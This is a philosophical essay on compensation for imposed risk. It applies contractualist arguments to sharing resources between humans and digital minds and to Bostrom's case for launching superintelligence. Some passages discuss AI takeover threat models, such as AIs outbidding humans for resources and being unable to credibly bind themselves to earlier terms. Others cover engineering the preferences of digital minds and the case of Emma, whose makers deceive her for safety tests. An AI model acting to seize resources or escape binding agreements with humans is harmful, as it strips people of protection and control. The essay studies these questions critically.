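### Compensation as a condition of the risk

Kumar argued in 2015 that a principle permitting air travel could answer the objections of people on the ground if it required airlines to take due care and gave anyone they injured a claim to compensation. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) summarizes the underlying account of wrongdoing, on which one person wrongs another by exposing them to an impermissibly high risk. To decide whether a risk is too high, we compare people's reasons for wanting to engage in that type of activity with others'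 reasons for wanting protection from it, discounting possible harms by their improbability. A driver who speeds past a parent and child wrongs them both, even if neither is harmed. Actual harm may affect what redress the driver owes, but not whether they were wronged.

On this account, if a 1% risk of dropping to 1 was too high, the officials wronged all thousand people, including the 990 who won. If the risk was acceptable, they wronged nobody, so the ten losers' claim to compensation can't rest on any wrong in the draw itself. Compensation must instead be one of the terms on which the draw was permissible, and officials who run the draw and then refuse to pay break those terms. In practice, they need to arrange the compensation before anyone knows who will need it.

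Endörfer finds Kumar's conditions puzzling, because an ex ante contractualist would still permit air travel if neither care nor compensation were possible. Cai (2022) offers an explanation in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*. Cai argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would produce a similar benefit, so they can reject an uncompensated risk when compensation is available. Cai's principle requires a guarantee that compensation will reasonably reduce the harm victims suffer. Cai also argues that many common risks are by-products of the institutions a society has chosen, and that everyone who benefits from a risk should help compensate its victims, which supports social insurance.

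A guarantee would also reduce people's fear of becoming uncompensated victims. Endörfer replies that the risk is too small to cause much fear, and that a slightly larger advance payment could make up for any fear it does cause. That reply is reasonable for people under flight paths, but a 1% risk of losing nearly everything is much more frightening.

Not everyone would share the cost as widely as Cai does. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, describes a common view among rights theorists that someone who infringes another person's claim acquires a special duty to compensate them, at least partly. If the thousand people own what the scheme takes, this duty seems to fall on the officials. But Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, holds that people can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault, since it is often right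 to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. Many people can share such responsibility. The 990 winners took nothing from anyone, but they gained from a draw in which ten others lost nearly everything, so it seems reasonable to ask them to contribute. The officials would probably have to raise the money from the winners anyway.

### Insuring the thousand

Cai's requirement that compensation "reasonably" reduce the harm leaves open how much the losers should receive. Raising ten people from 1 to 10 takes 90 units, or about 0.09 from each of the 990 winners. If the winners instead shared everything equally with the losers, all thousand people would be certain to get 13.87, because total welfare after the draw is 990 × 14 + 10 × 1 = 13,870. These figures assume that welfare can be transferred between people without loss.

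| Version | Each loser | Each winner | Expected utility for each person beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uninsured scheme | 1 | 14 | 13.87 |
| Losers restored to 10 | 10 | 13.91 | 13.87 |
| Full pooling | 13.87 | 13.87 | 13.87 |

The three versions of the scheme have the same expected utility, so ex ante contractualists have no reason to choose one over another. The welfare numbers already include aversion to risk, so nobody can appeal to it separately. If running the insurance used up just 10 units, everyone's expected utility with insurance would fall to 13.86. Ex ante Pareto would then require officials to leave ten people at 1 to improve each person's prospects by a hundredth of a unit.

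Ex post contractualists have to insure the losers, though not fully if the only alternative is to cancel the scheme. If the winners raise a loser to just over 6, the loser's complaint is slightly less than 4, while cancelling the scheme would cost each winner slightly more than that. But the winners could also give more. Raising the losers from 6 to 10 would cost each winner only another 0.04, and going from there to full pooling would cost about 0.04 more. At each step a loser has far more at stake than any winner, so someone who compares the largest complaints will choose full pooling.

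That goes beyond full compensation in Nozick's sense, which would only return the losers to 10. Perhaps the losers have a claim to what the scheme took from them but not to a share of the winnings. This limit is reasonable if the winners' gains come from elsewhere, but harder to defend if they come from using the losers' holdings.

Even the less generous version leaves nobody below 10. It passes the ordinary Pareto test, which the uninsured lottery failed, so officials don't need to tell anyone that a good chance made up for a loss. Officials could run this version instead, so a defender of the uninsured lottery has to explain why they shouldn't. The lottery raises everyone's expected utility to 13.87, but the insured version does too, so that isn't a reason to prefer the lottery. A better defence would be that officials offered cover at a fair price and the losers turned it down, or that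 insured people would take less care and so cause more losses.

Insurance also removes Frick's objection to carrying out the names-first version, (e). When the officials come to collect on Friday, the ten would have 10 whether the officials stopped or continued, so they no longer have a complaint about their welfare. But the promise has to be reliable, because the ten must hand over their holdings before they receive anything.

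Timing also matters if a hidden fact determines who will lose, as in (c). If people can find out whether they have the gene before deciding whether to buy insurance, only the ten who have it will want insurance. Each of them would then need to pay 9 for cover worth 9. The officials would have to sign everyone up before testing, or make the insurance compulsory.

Paying the losers in full doesn't answer every objection. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people load five of a revolver's six chambers, aim at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, provided they compensate the victim in full. The rule is clearly unacceptable. Endörfer explains this with Kumar's distinction between objections to what happens to people and objections to the kind of conduct a rule permits, such as conduct that threatens their autonomy. Taking someone's farm for a lottery is less outrageous than shooting at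 her legs, but even if compensation restores her welfare to 10, she may object for the same sort of reason, because nobody asked her.

### Complaints about harm and complaints about risk

Suikkanen, who counts both harm and risk, illustrates the view with a man who plays Russian roulette on somebody else. The victim can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and about the injury as well if it does. Contractualists can add the two complaints together because both belong to the same person.

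Suikkanen leaves open how much weight a risk should have. He argues that some version of his view will give the right verdicts about cases like the vaccines, whatever those verdicts are. This makes the view hard to test on any single case, but we can choose a weight that fits one case and apply it to another.

In the case of the vaccines for a million children, a paralysed leg is a loss of 2 from full health and death is a loss of 10. A child who receives Vaccine 1 is certain to lose 2, so the expected loss is also 2. A child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 loses 10, but the expected loss was only 0.01. If expected and actual losses count equally, the complaint is 4 under Vaccine 1 and 10.01 under Vaccine 2, so we should use Vaccine 1. Suikkanen wants to favour Vaccine 2, which requires a unit of expected loss to count for slightly more than four units of actual loss.

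With a weight of four, a loser in the uninsured scheme has a complaint of 9 + (4 × 0.09), or about 9.4. If the scheme is cancelled, someone who would have won can complain that they missed a gain of 4 and had a 99% chance of missing it. If missing a gain counts the same as suffering a loss, their complaint is 4 + (4 × 3.96), or nearly 20. So anyone who sets the weight high enough to approve Vaccine 2 should also prefer the uninsured scheme to no scheme.

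The same view still requires insurance when it is available. Without insurance, a loser ends up 9 units below the level that insurance would have guaranteed, and everyone has an expected loss of 0.09. With insurance, a winner gives up about 0.09, and everyone's expected loss is still 0.09 because each person has a 99% chance of winning. The expected losses cancel out whatever weight we give them, leaving the loser's 9 against the winner's 0.09. Suikkanen doesn't discuss compensation, but this result gives his view an advantage over both of the views he combines. His view permits gambles like Vaccine 2, which ordinary ex post contractualism forbids, and it explains why insurance matters, which ex ante contractualism can't do when the expected utilities are equal.

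Another worry is that people might deserve payment for every risk they live through. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* notes that if a risk is itself a harm, many more actions would call for compensation. In *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, Ferretti describes the two policies people usually consider, paying everyone exposed to a risk and paying only those it eventually harms. Paying for exposure makes no difference in the thousand-person scheme, where everyone would pay 0.09 and receive 0.09. But air passengers would owe Jeb's neighbours 50 cents each as well as insuring them.

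Endörfer also considers that combination and objects that a risk-neutral person would be just as happy with $1 and no insurance. Suikkanen can answer that Jeb's injury gives him a separate complaint, which no advance payment for the risk was meant to cover.

### When the winners can't make up the loss

Money usually does more for people who have little, so the winners might give up only half a unit for each unit a loser gains. Restoring the losers would then take 45 units from the winners, and everyone's expected utility would rise to about 13.92. The insured version would then be better than the uninsured one by the ex ante Pareto principle itself.

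Some losses are much harder to replace, and money may be little comfort to someone who has lost a family farm. If the winners must give up two units to provide a loser with one, compensation lowers everyone's expected utility to 13.78, and ex ante Pareto favours the uninsured lottery. Yet the winners could still restore all ten losers to 10 and keep about 13.8 each. They gained 3,960 units in total and the losers need 90, so the winners could do this without dropping below 10 as long as they gave up no more than 44 units for each unit a loser received. Endörfer points out that the people who would have to provide compensation can also object to a scheme, and that it should not go ahead if their burden would be too heavy. Here, compensation would have to be extraordinarily wasteful to burden the winners that much.

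The number of losers matters too. Restoring each loser takes 9 units, and each winner has only 4 units of gain to contribute, so the winners can restore everyone as long as no more than 307 people lose. With separate 1% risks, as in (b), the chance that more than 20 people lose is less than 1 in 500.

In version (d), however, a bad draw leaves no winners to contribute. An outside insurer could offer cover at the same fair price, but it would need 9,000 units in reserve to pay the claims, almost as much as the thousand people had in total at the start. Without one, they can limit the loss only by gambling less. If they could keep half of their resources out of the scheme, and their welfare changed in proportion, they would end up with 12 in the good case and 5.5 in the bad one, and their expected utility would fall from 13.87 to about 11.9. A change to the whole economy, including one that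 settles the human share in a digital economy, could present the same choice between higher expected utility and a smaller possible loss.

Compensation can't help the dead, though it can help their families. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation can correct unfairness when a risk is reversible but necessarily fails when it is irreversible, so we have a collective responsibility to regulate irreversible risks fairly beforehand. If the ten losers were going to die, nobody could object to the lottery by proposing an insured version that restored them. A defender of the lottery would again face the dispute between Frick and Otsuka over whether good prospects can justify the deaths.

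Endörfer takes a stricter ex post view, on which air travel over people like Jeb is impermissible if the debris would kill him and no passenger would lose anything comparable from a ban on flying. Perhaps airlines should not fly over residential areas, and officials should refuse building permits unless precautions are good enough that nobody expects a worker to die. Endörfer admits that this is demanding, but thinks it would be callous to accept foreseeable, irreversible harm to some people for much smaller benefits to others.

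The view does allow some fatal risks. James had defended letting ambulances break ordinary traffic rules on the grounds that each of us might need one. Endörfer instead argues that if speeding ambulances will kill one person, but two will die if ambulances obey the rules, the strongest complaints on each side are equally serious, so the extra life can break the tie. This reasoning wouldn't allow an ambulance to run a red light to deliver cold medicine.

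Endörfer also restricts the ban to foreseeable harm, but gives two definitions of foreseeable harm that don't match. Harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has a risk of about 1 in *n*, or if it is nearly certain that at least one of them will suffer it, and Endörfer treats these as equivalent. But when *n* is large, separate risks of 1 in *n*, as in Guns, give only about a 63% chance of a victim. Either definition also makes the ban depend on how many people we consider together, like the rule in Steuwer's example of California and its counties. An airline could consider each village along the route separately and find no grounds for a ban in any of them.

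## 2020 to 2026: dividing resources between humans and digital minds

Compensation after a loss depends on winners who are able and willing to pay. If the winners are digital minds that far outnumber humans and no longer need them, people who lose may have no way to collect. The kind of transition bargain Shulman and Bostrom look for would therefore have to protect humans from the start.

### Faster minds and more of them

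Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds might get more well-being than humans from the same resources. One is by thinking faster. Computer hardware runs at clock speeds millions of times higher than the rate at which neurons fire, so a humanlike digital mind could probably think at least thousands of times faster than a person, given enough hardware. It could then have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Digital minds could also multiply faster, because a company can copy software as fast as it can supply computers. A handful of them could become a large majority of the population within a fraction of a human lifetime.

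*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that copying doesn't quite fit the 2020 paper's definition of a super-beneficiary. A huge population of copies may produce more total well-being without using resources more efficiently than humans do.

The distinction matters a great deal to contractualists, who compare complaints one at a time rather than adding them up. Suppose the resources that would keep a woman alive for 40 years could instead give a hundred thousand digital minds one extra day each. None of them has a claim nearly as strong as hers, so a contractualist lets her keep the resources. But if the same resources would give one fast digital mind another 4,000 years of experience, that mind seems to have the larger complaint, and comparing complaints one at a time no longer protects the human.

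Large numbers of digital minds may come before minds with a far greater capacity for welfare than humans. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that computer systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050. The median forecast was that, if the first such system appeared by 2040, their combined welfare capacity would match that of a billion humans within five years. But most of the experts doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would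 contribute much of the total within ten years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

### Policies A, B and C

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100% of resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Someone who cares only about total well-being would consider C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A, because an economy of digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. They therefore find it attractive, ex ante, to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. The possible reasons they mention include protection against moral error, respect for the variety of people's moral views, and the strategic advantages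 of compromise.

The 90% estimate needs more support than they give it. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* suggests that they are relying on diminishing returns, where extra resources do little for people who are already very rich. It adds that Bostrom had earlier doubted that this would hold in a future with digital minds, since people might by then have invented expensive new ways to reach very high well-being.

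Under C, humans' 0.01% share would give them less than they have today until total resources had grown 10,000-fold (0.0001 × 10,000 = 1). At 3% growth a year, for example, that would take a little over 300 years. If the economy doubled every year, it would take just over 13.

How much further the economy must grow depends on how quickly people run out of worthwhile uses for resources. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a curve on which human welfare is 1 − e⁻ʳ, where *r* is human resources as a multiple of what humans had before AI. Welfare before AI is then 0.63, and it can never exceed 1. On this curve, C is 90% as good as A once the economy has grown about 23,000-fold. If instead every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of welfare, having one ten-thousandth as much puts humans four steps lower. C can then be 90% as good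 as A only if A puts humans forty steps above zero welfare, which requires 10⁴⁰ times the resources they have at zero. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if human welfare levels off fairly early.

If we accept it, we can work out when humans gain from the bargain. Let A be worth 1 to humans, B worth 0 and C worth 0.9. Without a bargain, humans get either A or B, so their expected utility equals their chance of A. They gain from C only if that chance is below 90%. In terms of total well-being, B is worth 1, C is worth 0.9999 and A is worth almost nothing, so C is an improvement unless the chance of B is above 99.99%. C is therefore better by both standards if the chance of A is between 0.01% and 90%.

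Shulman and Bostrom add that a compromise must also be permissible when the time comes to carry it out, and they suggest checking whether we would accept the same measures among humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how often they did so, or make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share a single vote with their copies. Similar limits on digital minds may be acceptable. The test is sensible, but it supports rules about creating minds better than it supports a fixed share of resources for humans, because a child from the machine would still need food even if its parents had broken the rules.

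### A theory that yields 0.01%

Many theories of value give no reason to reserve anything for humans. If the resources that support one happy person could support ten digital minds who are each much happier, replacing the person would raise both total and average well-being. It would also raise the prioritarian total, because there are many digital minds and none of them is badly off.

Group prioritarianism, a 2024 view, avoids this result by giving extra weight to the worse-off group instead of the worse-off individual. A simple version adds the square roots of the two groups' total well-being. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get 0.01%, the same as in C. Using logarithms instead of square roots gives each group half,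 however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

The theory can thus support very different divisions, depending on the formula. With square roots, its support for giving humans a share is also weak. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient and maintaining a separate human share wastes 0.1% of all resources, giving super-beneficiaries everything is just as good. The theory also needs a reason for treating humans and super-beneficiaries as the groups that count. If each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism.

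The theory treats worlds with different groups as impossible to rank, to avoid implying that we could improve the world just by creating new groups. Humans can therefore use it to choose a division of resources after super-beneficiaries exist, but not to decide whether to create them.

### What humans would otherwise have

Whether a bargain is a gain depends on what we compare it with. The next table uses Mohseni's curve and assumes the economy has grown about 23,000-fold, so C is worth 0.9. The last column shows the share humans would need to be better off than under each alternative.

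| What humans would otherwise have | Value to humans | Share above which a bargain is a gain |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of A | 0.95 | 0.013% |
| A 90% chance of A | 0.90 | 0.010% |
| Life as it was before AI | 0.63 | 0.0043% |
| A 50% chance of A | 0.50 | 0.0030% |
| A 1% chance of A | 0.01 | 0.00004% |

In the bottom row, every human could gain in expectation from a bargain that left humanity with about 1% of what it had before AI.

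Mohseni explains that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be much less than it had before the two sides met. An AI could put humans in this position without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The two sides might then reach a peaceful agreement that both prefer to no agreement but that leaves humans worse off than before AI. Mohseni uses life before AI as the baseline because many people hope that humans and AI will benefit each other, and that hope implies this standard. He doesn't claim that it is the right standard for every purpose.

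If people really have only a 1% chance of A, they have good reason to accept a bargain that improves on it. But that doesn't excuse whoever put them in this position. A company might build a dangerous system and then offer everyone a small guaranteed share of the proceeds. It could truthfully say that the offer improves each person's prospects, but this would not justify building the system. To judge the company's whole plan, we have to start from what people could expect before it created the danger, so Dworkin's question to Posner, "before what?", is just as important here.

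How humans divide their share among themselves also matters. If the economy grows a million-fold, C gives humanity 100 times its present total. If people split that equally, anyone who now has more than 100 times the average would end up with less. A gain for humanity as a whole is therefore not enough to satisfy ex ante Pareto.

### A fixed share, a draw and a share that can shrink

The verdicts below come from extending the arguments of Frick, Otsuka, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve to digital minds. We assume for now that the digital minds already exist, that their interests count as much as ours, and that we can compare their gains and losses with ours.

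Suppose first that C is guaranteed, so that prospects and outcomes coincide. Under C, the digital minds get one ten-thousandth less resources than under B. If they share the loss evenly, a mind that would otherwise have 10,000 years of experience loses about one year, while under B each human loses everything. Humans are 0.1 lower on the scale above under C than under A, but under A the digital minds get nothing. Frick, Otsuka, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would all have reason to prefer C to both A and B.

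Suppose the alternative to C is a draw with a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of B. For humans this is a correlated risk, so the chance that somebody loses equals each person's chance of losing. Frick and Otsuka would therefore discount a human complaint by the same amount. If only humans mattered, ex ante Pareto would require the draw, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. As with other risks that everyone shares, the Principle of Full Information wouldn't settle the question.

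Including the digital minds changes the answer. They win exactly when humans lose, much like Adam and Bill. If we knew that A would win, we should still choose C, because it gives the digital minds nearly everything they could want and leaves humans only slightly worse off. If we knew that B would win, we should choose C for the sake of the humans. The Principle of Full Information therefore favours C even if humans have a 95% chance of winning the draw. Otsuka would agree, since the draw is certain to leave one side with nothing.

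Frick would also choose C if he judged complaints by each party's prospects. Each human gives up only 0.05 by accepting C over the draw, while each digital mind's prospects rise from 0.05 to almost 1. His argument for considering one child at a time doesn't support the draw, because although we can keep adding humans for whom the draw is a good bet, the first digital mind we add has the opposite prospects. As Endörfer notes about a different set of cases, Frick's method works only if the choice breaks down into individual gambles with the same risks.

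This agreement holds only if the digital minds exist whichever side wins. If nobody ever creates them when humans win, A leaves no digital mind with a complaint. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would then have no reason to choose C if they knew that A would win, and their principle would no longer settle the choice.

In a third scheme, humans start with their 0.01%, but digital minds may vote for further transfers once they are the majority. This is quite possible because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, ordinary democratic principles would give such a majority control over taxes and property. If there is an 80% chance that the human share survives and a 20% chance that the digital minds vote to take all of it, the scheme is worth 0.72 to humans. That is better than an even chance of A, so humans might well accept the scheme knowing the risk.

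Frick's decomposition test requires each voluntary step to be justifiable when someone takes it, so it would still apply to the vote. By then each human is about to lose 0.9, and the digital minds are about to gain one ten-thousandth of their resources. Good prospects at the start don't justify taking the human share then. Otsuka would also object to the original scheme, because it includes a 20% chance that people will lose everything even though a binding share was possible. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can reach the same conclusion with the extended version of their principle, because a binding share is just as good if the vote never happens and better if it does.

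But the decomposition test does not always favour humans, because enforcing C is also a voluntary step. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete older digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Suppose an older mind that could have lived for thousands of years is about to be deleted, while a wealthy human's hobby uses enough computing power to keep it running. The digital mind has much more at stake, and officials who protect the human's share could hardly justify this to the digital mind by saying that C looked fair a century earlier. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's concern for whoever is worst off also favours the digital mind. Requiring every creator of a digital mind to provide for it in advance would help, because fewer minds would need the human share.

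### Who takes the risk and who benefits

In the thousand-person scheme, everyone who might lose also stood to gain. Under C, nearly all the resources go to minds that mostly don't exist when humans make the bargain. Humans may also benefit from a richer economy and perhaps from longer lives, but they risk being left with nothing if the bargain collapses. In that case, no lucky humans will remain to insure the unlucky ones. A human who loses everything is therefore in some ways more like Jeb, who is hurt by other people's flights, than like one of the ten losers.

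Applying ex ante Pareto only to humans also leaves open what digital minds may claim. A policy of creating millions of conscious workers, giving them nothing and dividing what they produce among humans might improve every human's prospects. It would then pass any test that counted only humans. If we include the workers, the policy is no longer better for everyone, and the principle doesn't rank it. A defender of C who wants to argue from prospects has to show that they are good for both humans and digital minds.

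### Minds built to agree

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to make C last would be to create a large majority of digital minds who have very good lives, want to uphold C and will design their successors to want the same. They recognize that it may be objectionable to engineer someone's preferences to ensure their consent. Many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to give their children specific loyalties.

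Shulman and Bostrom mention two differences. The designer of a digital mind may have no natural default and so has to choose its preferences. A digital mind could also be more unified than a person, so that respect for the human share wouldn't conflict with its deeper desires. The first difference shows only that designers have to choose. Parents also have to choose how to raise their children, but they may not train them to be servants.

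Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, are more doubtful about engineered consent. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers erase her memories, alter her thoughts and deceive her until she reliably shares their goals. Emma can't have consented to the process that made her willing to consent. Her consent also has to be informed, but the safety tests work only if she doesn't know what is happening. Because training changes her so much, her agreement at one stage is poor evidence of what she would accept at another. They also argue that we need better evidence of consent when a procedure harms someone for other people's benefit. For example, we require stronger evidence from a person who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient who agrees to routine treatment.

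They also discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it to fly into the Sun and to be overjoyed about it. Its enthusiasm doesn't remove every objection, since its makers may have given it too little self-respect or no real opportunity to reconsider its values.

C requires far less of digital minds than this, since giving up one ten-thousandth of one's resources is more like paying a small tax than flying into the Sun. If digital minds could examine the arrangement, argue against it and change their values, their continued support would be worth something. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes minimum standards that would help, under which sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and indicate that they want to leave their situation.

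Still, engineered agreement can't be what makes C fair, because designers could obtain the same agreement to almost anything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind might have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a particular red button at least once. Such minds would not object to A. If designers made them want humans to have everything, A would be better than C for every human and, if satisfying preferences is what matters, for every digital mind too. Ex ante Pareto would then favour A, but only because the designers had chosen the minds' preferences. In Enoch's terms, these minds might live by their own deep commitments, but the designers would have had the final say about what those commitments were.

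Bradley and Saad also reject an argument that resembles ex ante compensation. Emma's makers might say that they could harm her if they also gave her enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that you can't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that you once helped her get a large pay rise. Benefits to later versions of Emma do even less to compensate the earlier versions that her makers deleted. By the same reasoning, creating a happy digital majority would not make up for harming the minds that developers used to learn how to create it.

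### Bargains and the power to keep them

Some recent proposals would let AI systems make agreements of their own. According to Mohseni's summary, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that rights to own property and make contracts would let AIs and humans benefit from repeated trade. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports Salib's view that if we treat AIs as property, any that want power will have to seize it instead of negotiating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also sees a case for giving digital people such rights, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by increasing their legitimate power.

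Mohseni doubts that these rights would protect humans for long. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them better off than they were before AI only if the share of its output that depends on humans, plus the share they could destroy in a conflict, is larger than the share of resources they need. Growth lowers the share they need. If it falls to 0.01%, an AI that depends on humans for slightly more than 0.01% of its output might have enough reason to cooperate, provided that human workers and institutions can function on so little. But growth doesn't give an AI a reason to provide even 0.01% once it no longer needs humans and could not be harmed by them.

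Humans would then have to rely on the AI's concern for them. Mohseni represents this concern as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI puts on human welfare instead of its own goals. If *x* is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before AI, *b* is their welfare at that point and *κ* is the value the AI could achieve with all the resources, the weight must be at least *κx*/(*κx* + *b*). With *x* at 0.01% and *b* at 0.63, a *κ* of 10,000 requires a weight of about 0.61, and a *κ* of a million requires more than 0.99. The exact figures depend on how we measure human welfare and value to the AI. The required weight rises with *κ* because the resources left to humans become more valuable to the AI. If *x* shrinks in proportion, the required weight stays the same.

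The AI might promise to respect the human share before it becomes so powerful, but Mohseni points out that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. He recommends that humans build ways to bind AI systems to future terms while they can still halt the transition. Even then, the arrangement would have to hold against AI systems that may later be able to outthink its enforcers.

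Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar case for early agreements between humans. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of getting 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1. If each tenfold increase is equally valuable to them, the gamble is worth only 100 guaranteed units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. The surplus from a deal is 9,800 units at even odds, but falls to about 6,000 when one side has a 90% chance of winning and to about 880 when it has a 99% chance. The same reasoning suggests that humans should seek something like C early, because by the time they know that digital minds will prevail, they may have nothing left to offer.

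Forethought also distinguishes regret at losing a fair bet from the realization that a bet was unwise even given what one knew at the time. To limit unwise bets, Forethought suggests letting later judges cancel badly conceived deals, or capping what each person can stake at, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. C would far exceed such a cap if humans start with a claim to everything, since they would be signing away 99.99% of it.

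Forethought argues for early deals partly because they improve the prospects of everyone involved and make nobody else worse off. That may not be true if digital minds count too. If the two governments divide all future resources between their human citizens, they have in effect chosen A, and any digital minds they later create will have a claim against both of them. A bargain that includes digital minds is best made before anyone knows which side will be stronger, but most of the digital minds won't exist yet. Humans would have to negotiate on their behalf, and might later design the minds who are supposed to agree.

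## 2021 to 2026: the argument that everyone now alive gains from superintelligence

Humans can benefit from a bargain with digital minds only if they survive the arrival of AI powerful enough to make such minds possible. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) to be launched, given that it might kill them all. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

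Bostrom's paper is the most explicit recent argument from the expected interests of existing people. It deliberately leaves out many considerations, including future generations and digital minds with moral status. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Two earlier models addressed how much risk from AI people should accept. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that accumulate while we wait. Binder found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones (2024) found that people should tolerate much more risk from AI if AI also reduces mortality.

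### Forty years or 1,400

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

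(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

A smaller reward justifies much less risk. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It rises to 67% if life after a successful launch is also twice as good.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said the 1,400 figure was somewhat arbitrary and only illustrated that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. But the formula puts no upper limit on the figure. At 14,000 years the threshold is 99.7%, and a long enough lifespan would outweigh any risk short of certainty.

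This happens because the formula treats every year as equally valuable. Someone who valued years that way would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom recognizes that most people would refuse the toss, and a later version of the model gives extra years diminishing value, using a typical figure from health economics. For a life of known length, and ignoring any preference for having years sooner, that figure makes the value of remaining life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would still accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining years.

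Many people are probably more cautious than that. If each doubling of remaining life raises its value by the same proportion, we can work out how much risk a person should accept to have 1,400 years left instead of 40, which is slightly more than five doublings.

| Largest risk of death the person would run to double their remaining life | Largest risk they should run for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
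|---|---|
| 50% (all years count equally) | 97% |
| 40% (the health economics figure) | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

Since expected utility reflects each person's attitude to risk, ex ante Pareto requires a launch only if the risk is low enough for the most cautious person alive. If that person is in the bottom row, the highest acceptable risk is 5%, even though a launch with a 90% risk would still raise everyone's life expectancy.

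### Each person and the average

Even if we count years equally, a gamble that raises the average can be bad for some people, because those with more years left have more to lose. The next table gives thresholds for the average person, for someone with 60 years left (such as a young adult in a rich country) and for someone aged about 80 with nine years left. The last row applies a discount rate of 3% a year, one of the rates in the paper. At that rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year today. That row is also based on the paper's assumption that a person's yearly risk of death stays constant until the launch.

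| If the launch succeeds | 60 years left | 40 years left | 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can expect 1,400 years | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Everyone gains 20 years | 25% | 33% | 69% |
| Everyone can expect 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 34% | 44% | 78% |

Age makes almost no difference with 1,400 years at stake and no discounting, but it matters a great deal in the other rows. Suppose the risk is 30% and success adds 20 years. The average person's remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 42 years (0.7 × 60), while the younger person's falls from 60 to 56 (0.7 × 80), so the launch passes a test based on the average but fails ex ante Pareto.

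All these figures also assume that everyone receives the new medicine. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country, or the people who carry out the launch, might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope. Yet whether everyone gains depends on how the benefits are distributed. Someone with 40 years left and a one in ten chance of getting the treatment can expect 176 years after a successful launch (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40), so their threshold is 77%. For someone with no chance of getting it, and nothing else to gain, any risk is too much. If even one person is in that position, the principle does not require a launch.

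Failure may also be worse than death. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that whoever controls the AI might keep large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If failure were as bad for a person as 1,400 good years would be good, the 97% threshold would drop to 49%.

These corrections weaken the claim but do not refute it. A risk of 2%, for example, would still be well below most of the thresholds above if the benefits reached everyone. So far, however, the comparison has been between launching now and never launching.

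### Now, later or never

For ex ante Pareto to require a launch now, it must also be better for everyone than waiting. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people will die before it happens. In Bostrom's first timing model, the launch date that maximizes life expectancy is

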